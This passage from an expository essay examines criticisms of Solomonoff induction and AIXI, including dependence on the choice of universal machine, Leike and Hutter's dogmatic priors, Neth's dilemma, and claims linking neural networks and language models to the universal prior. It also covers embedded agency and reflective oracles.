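|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This is because V can run any program written for U if an interpreter comes first, and U can run V's programs in the same way. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter and does not depend on x. Changing the machine therefore adds at most about c bits to M's total log loss. If c is 500, the bound on the total squared error for a source of 1,000 bits rises from about 347 to 520.

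Sterkenburg warns that the constant can matter. For any fixed data, we can choose a universal machine that makes the difference in complexity as large as we like, even though the difference per bit between any two fixed machines shrinks to zero as the data grow. For any string, however irregular, some universal machine has a one-bit program that prints it.

Suppose a machine has a one-bit program, 1, that prints a million zeros and then ones forever. To run any ordinary program on this machine, we put a 0 in front of it. If "zeros forever" takes 10 bits on an ordinary machine, it takes 11 here. After a million zeros, the two hypotheses still have weights of 2^-1 and 2^-11. Leaving out all other hypotheses, the mixture predicts a 1 with probability 1024/1025. The million observations have not corrected this bias because both hypotheses predicted all of them. One more zero would correct it,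 and the mixture's log loss on that zero would be about ten bits.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls such machines "gruesome", after a puzzle published by the philosopher Nelson Goodman in 1955. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but in a language where "grue" is a basic word, "green" takes longer to define. Program length alone therefore can't explain why we should expect the next emerald to be green.

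Rathmanner and Hutter reply that we should use a natural machine, one with no extreme biases. They suggest counting a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on some reference machine that everyone accepts. This test excludes a machine with a long irregular string built in, because its interpreter would have to contain the string. But it doesn't clearly exclude the machine in the example, whose interpreter needs only a short instruction to count to a million. Rathmanner and Hutter also admit that there is no agreed reference machine, and that looking for the most natural one is circular.

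Their second reply is to put everything we already know in front of the new data. With all of science as its input, M should depend much less on the choice of machine. This reduces the weight of hypotheses that fit the record badly, but a hypothesis that fits the whole record and predicts a break from its pattern tomorrow can still have a large weight if the machine gives it a short program. However, each such failure uses up part of the constant c, so in pure prediction a badly chosen machine can cause only a limited amount of error.

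### Agents that never find out

A bad prior can do unlimited damage to an agent, because the agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no invariance theorem limits this damage for AIXI, the agent based on Solomonoff induction. The paper's "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy.

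Suppose the policy is to stay in a room, where the agent expects a reward of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that matches the ordinary mixture's predictions for as long as the agent stays, but gives no reward ever again once it leaves. They give this environment about 99 percent of the total weight and the ordinary mixture about 1 percent. The agent now expects a reward of at most 0.01 from leaving, so it stays. While it stays, both parts of the new mixture predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change and the agent never learns the real reward outside, which might be 1.

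The new prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment some weight. AIXI leaves the room only if it comes to expect almost no reward from staying.

Another of their examples works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of, say, 100 actions, each with two options. The machine starts every program with 100 bits that determine which actions to switch to the other option. All patterns of switches are equally likely, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does, which makes every policy optimal. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program has more than 100 bits, and the example fails if the agent takes more than 100 actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, from taking any action.

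These priors also affect a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI can score close to the minimum if the scoring prior differs from its own, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum under some prior.

One remedy is to make AIXI explore more than it would under its prior alone. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* doubts that this is enough, arguing that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced, while an agent with a bad prior might face environments that behave normally throughout the exploration and cause disaster later. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of machine.

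### Neth's dilemma

M depends on the choice of universal machine, and defenders often answer that, for prediction, different versions of M converge. Any two versions dominate each other up to a constant factor. If we normalize them so that their probabilities sum to one, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins applies. As the two predictors see more of the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, except on sequences with a combined probability of zero. Defenders answer the separate problem that M is uncomputable by saying that we can approximate it. Neth argues that these two answers conflict.

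Putnam's diagonal argument shows that every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one predictor gives positive probability to something a second rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving toward complete disagreement as they see the same data.

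Suppose one learner treats all bits as fair coin tosses, and another gives half its weight to that hypothesis and half to "zeros forever". If the first ten bits are zeros, the second learner is 99.9 percent sure that a 1 will never come. The first learner gives that outcome a probability of zero, however many zeros it sees. Better approximations to M would agree about such an easy sequence, but could disagree in the same way about sequences that take longer to compute.

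We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. They would then converge, but they would all assume that the same computable patterns never occur, and Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid such assumptions.

Someone might also reply that their real probabilities come from M, and that they use the approximation only to calculate them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could hold uncomputable beliefs. But he finds it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior.

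Despite the dilemma, two mixtures can still agree in many ordinary cases. If both give the true source positive weight, their predictions converge to its probabilities and therefore to each other. This will satisfy subjective Bayesians, who already regard a prior as a set of personal assumptions, but it does not give them a universal prior.

### What does Occam's razor add?

Solomonoff induction's reliability comes from dominance, as Sterkenburg stresses. A mixture could give some long programs more weight than some short ones and still learn, as long as every hypothesis had some weight. Solomonoff induction is therefore a weaker mathematical defense of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, than it appears.

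He also points out that the link with program length depends on how one formulates the theory. For example, feeding a universal machine biased coin tosses defines the same set of predictors as feeding it fair ones, but with a biased coin, two programs of the same length can have different probabilities. More generally, every predictor assigns higher probability to strings with shorter descriptions in some code, because one can always give a string of probability p a code word of about −log₂ p bits.

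A weak version of Occam's razor follows from arithmetic. A prior's weights add up to at most one, so no more than a million hypotheses can each have a weight above one millionth. Only finitely many programs have any given length, so all sufficiently complex hypotheses must have very little weight. But a prior can still give more weight to a particular 200-bit hypothesis than to a particular 100-bit one.

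The weights 2^-K rule this out, but that helps only if the sources we meet have short programs in the chosen language.

### What counts as an approximation?

Sterkenburg's objection to the gold standard is that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to some version of M. Suppose we want to defend a foolish rule that always bets that the next bit will differ from the last. We can design a universal machine that runs this rule when its input begins with a 1, and runs any other program only if it begins with a million zeros. If we allow each program fewer than a million steps, only the foolish rule produces any output. As we allow more steps, the approximations approach the full M for this machine, so the foolish rule counts as an early approximation to it.

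Calling a learner an approximation to M therefore doesn't tell us how well it predicts. Approximations to simpler limits also vary widely in quality. The series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … approaches π but needs billions of terms to give ten correct decimals, while a formula John Machin found in 1706 needs fewer than ten. Similarly, a chess program that looks a few moves ahead can play well or badly, depending on how well it judges the positions it reaches.

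The advice to approximate M is also hard to follow without knowing which machine to use. Sterkenburg thinks the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He recommends thinking instead about a learner's inductive bias, the assumptions that make it learn some patterns more easily than others.

A stronger objection, raised in online discussions of the theory, is that comparing a learner with M can't explain why the learner is good. Averaging several models and penalizing complicated ones is good practice, but a program that does both is a computable predictor, so it is already one of the hypotheses in the mixture. M differs from it only by averaging over all such programs, which no program can do. Similarly, a strong chess player may choose the same moves as a committee of every possible player, weighted by past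 results, but the player doesn't find those moves by consulting a committee.

Defenders can answer that "approximation" describes a learner's behavior, not its inner workings. They can also point to useful methods, such as context tree weighting, that started from an ideal and added assumptions to make it practical. But the success of context tree weighting depends on how well its limited class of hypotheses fits the data, and M's general guarantees do not establish how good that fit is.

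### Networks that resemble the ideal

Researchers have recently compared neural networks with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a row of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. They repeatedly set a network's parameters at random and recorded how often each function came up. Functions with simple descriptions came up much more often, and the distribution used to draw the parameters made little difference.

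A function with seven inputs has a table of 128 outputs. If we filled in the table by tossing a coin, each of the 2^128 possible functions would be equally likely. In the networks, the probability of a function roughly followed 2^-L, where L is a measure of complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression. If the pattern held exactly, a function with L = 20 would be about a trillion times as likely as one with L = 60.

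This measures the networks' bias before training. The link to Solomonoff induction is an analogy, which Mingard and colleagues call a "qualitative similarity". Lempel–Ziv compression finds repeated segments, so it can't compress the binary digits of π, even though they have very low Kolmogorov complexity. Other complexity measures gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on Lempel–Ziv. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly important, but thinks that calling the bias a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity adds nothing. He thinks the useful question is which kinds of data suit this bias.

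In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove a closer connection. For any text x, they construct programs that print it. Each program contains a language model, a compressed version of x that the model can decode, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed for continuing the text. We can call the sum of 2^-length over these programs M′(x).

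M′ can't exceed M, even for a bad language model, because it sums over only some of the programs that M includes. Better training shortens the compressed text, which raises M′, but the proof doesn't bound the remaining gap. Wan and Mei also build the model's parameters into the universal machine, so the parameters don't count toward program length. A model with seven billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to write out, so the constant in the invariance theorem could be far larger than any text the model processes.

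For prediction, Wan and Mei derive that M′ gives each next token about a quarter of the probability the language model gives it. The factor is the same for every token, so it cancels. But M′ already contains the model's probabilities, so recovering them doesn't connect the model to M. That connection depends on treating M and M′ as approximately equal, with no bound on the error.

The factor of a quarter is also a problem for the claim that M′ approaches M. It lowers the probability M′ gives the text by two bits per token, so after 1,000 tokens that probability is about 2,000 bits below the model's own. By dominance, the probability M gives the text is never more than a fixed number of bits below the model's, however long the text is.

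Wan and Mei explain several abilities of language models by their resemblance to M. They say that adding parameters helps because it lets the model approximate the universal prior more precisely, but they do not measure its distance from that prior. They also report better text classification when the prompt contains examples on which the model had been less confident. Choosing such examples could help whether or not the model resembles M. Networks trained on random programs have a clearer connection to Solomonoff induction, because their training data come from a limited version of its prior.

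### Learners inside the world they predict

In Solomonoff's theory, the predictor is outside the world it predicts. It receives bits and makes predictions, and neither the predictions nor the computation behind them affects later bits. A real learner is part of the world it predicts, a situation researchers call embedded agency.

One difficulty is that the convergence theorem requires the true source to be among the hypotheses. If the world contains AIXI, a complete hypothesis about the world would have to compute AIXI's actions, which no program can do. If two AIXI agents played rock-paper-scissors, neither agent's hypotheses would include its opponent. Levin's wider class of hypotheses does include M, but it excludes a world that applies Putnam's construction to M, and M would never learn such a world.

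A second difficulty is that a real learner is smaller than the world it predicts. A computer with a billion bits of memory has 2^1,000,000,000 possible states. If the rest of the world has even one bit more, the computer can't have a separate state for each state of the world. A real learner therefore has to use simplified hypotheses, and all of them may be false in detail. The log-loss bound still applies to a mixture of such hypotheses, but it only limits how much worse the mixture can predict than each hypothesis in it.

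To deal with self-reference, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to print a 1, even when that program consults the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above one half, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 half the time, so there is no contradiction.

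With such an oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include worlds that contain other agents using the same oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. Like Self-AIXI, these agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. The paper reports a proof that the true universe is then among the hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. Two such agents can predict each other consistently, even though each one's behavior depends on its prediction of the other.

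Including the agent in its own hypotheses can also change its decisions. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will compare 3 points with 1 and cooperate. The universal prior favors this expectation, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

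This work addresses self-reference, but its agents still need a mixture over all computable universes and an oracle that no program can replace, and their prior still depends on a universal machine. Meulemans and colleagues suggest these agents as a possible gold standard for learning alongside other agents. Anyone approximating one on a computer would still have to choose a machine and decide which hypotheses to leave out.
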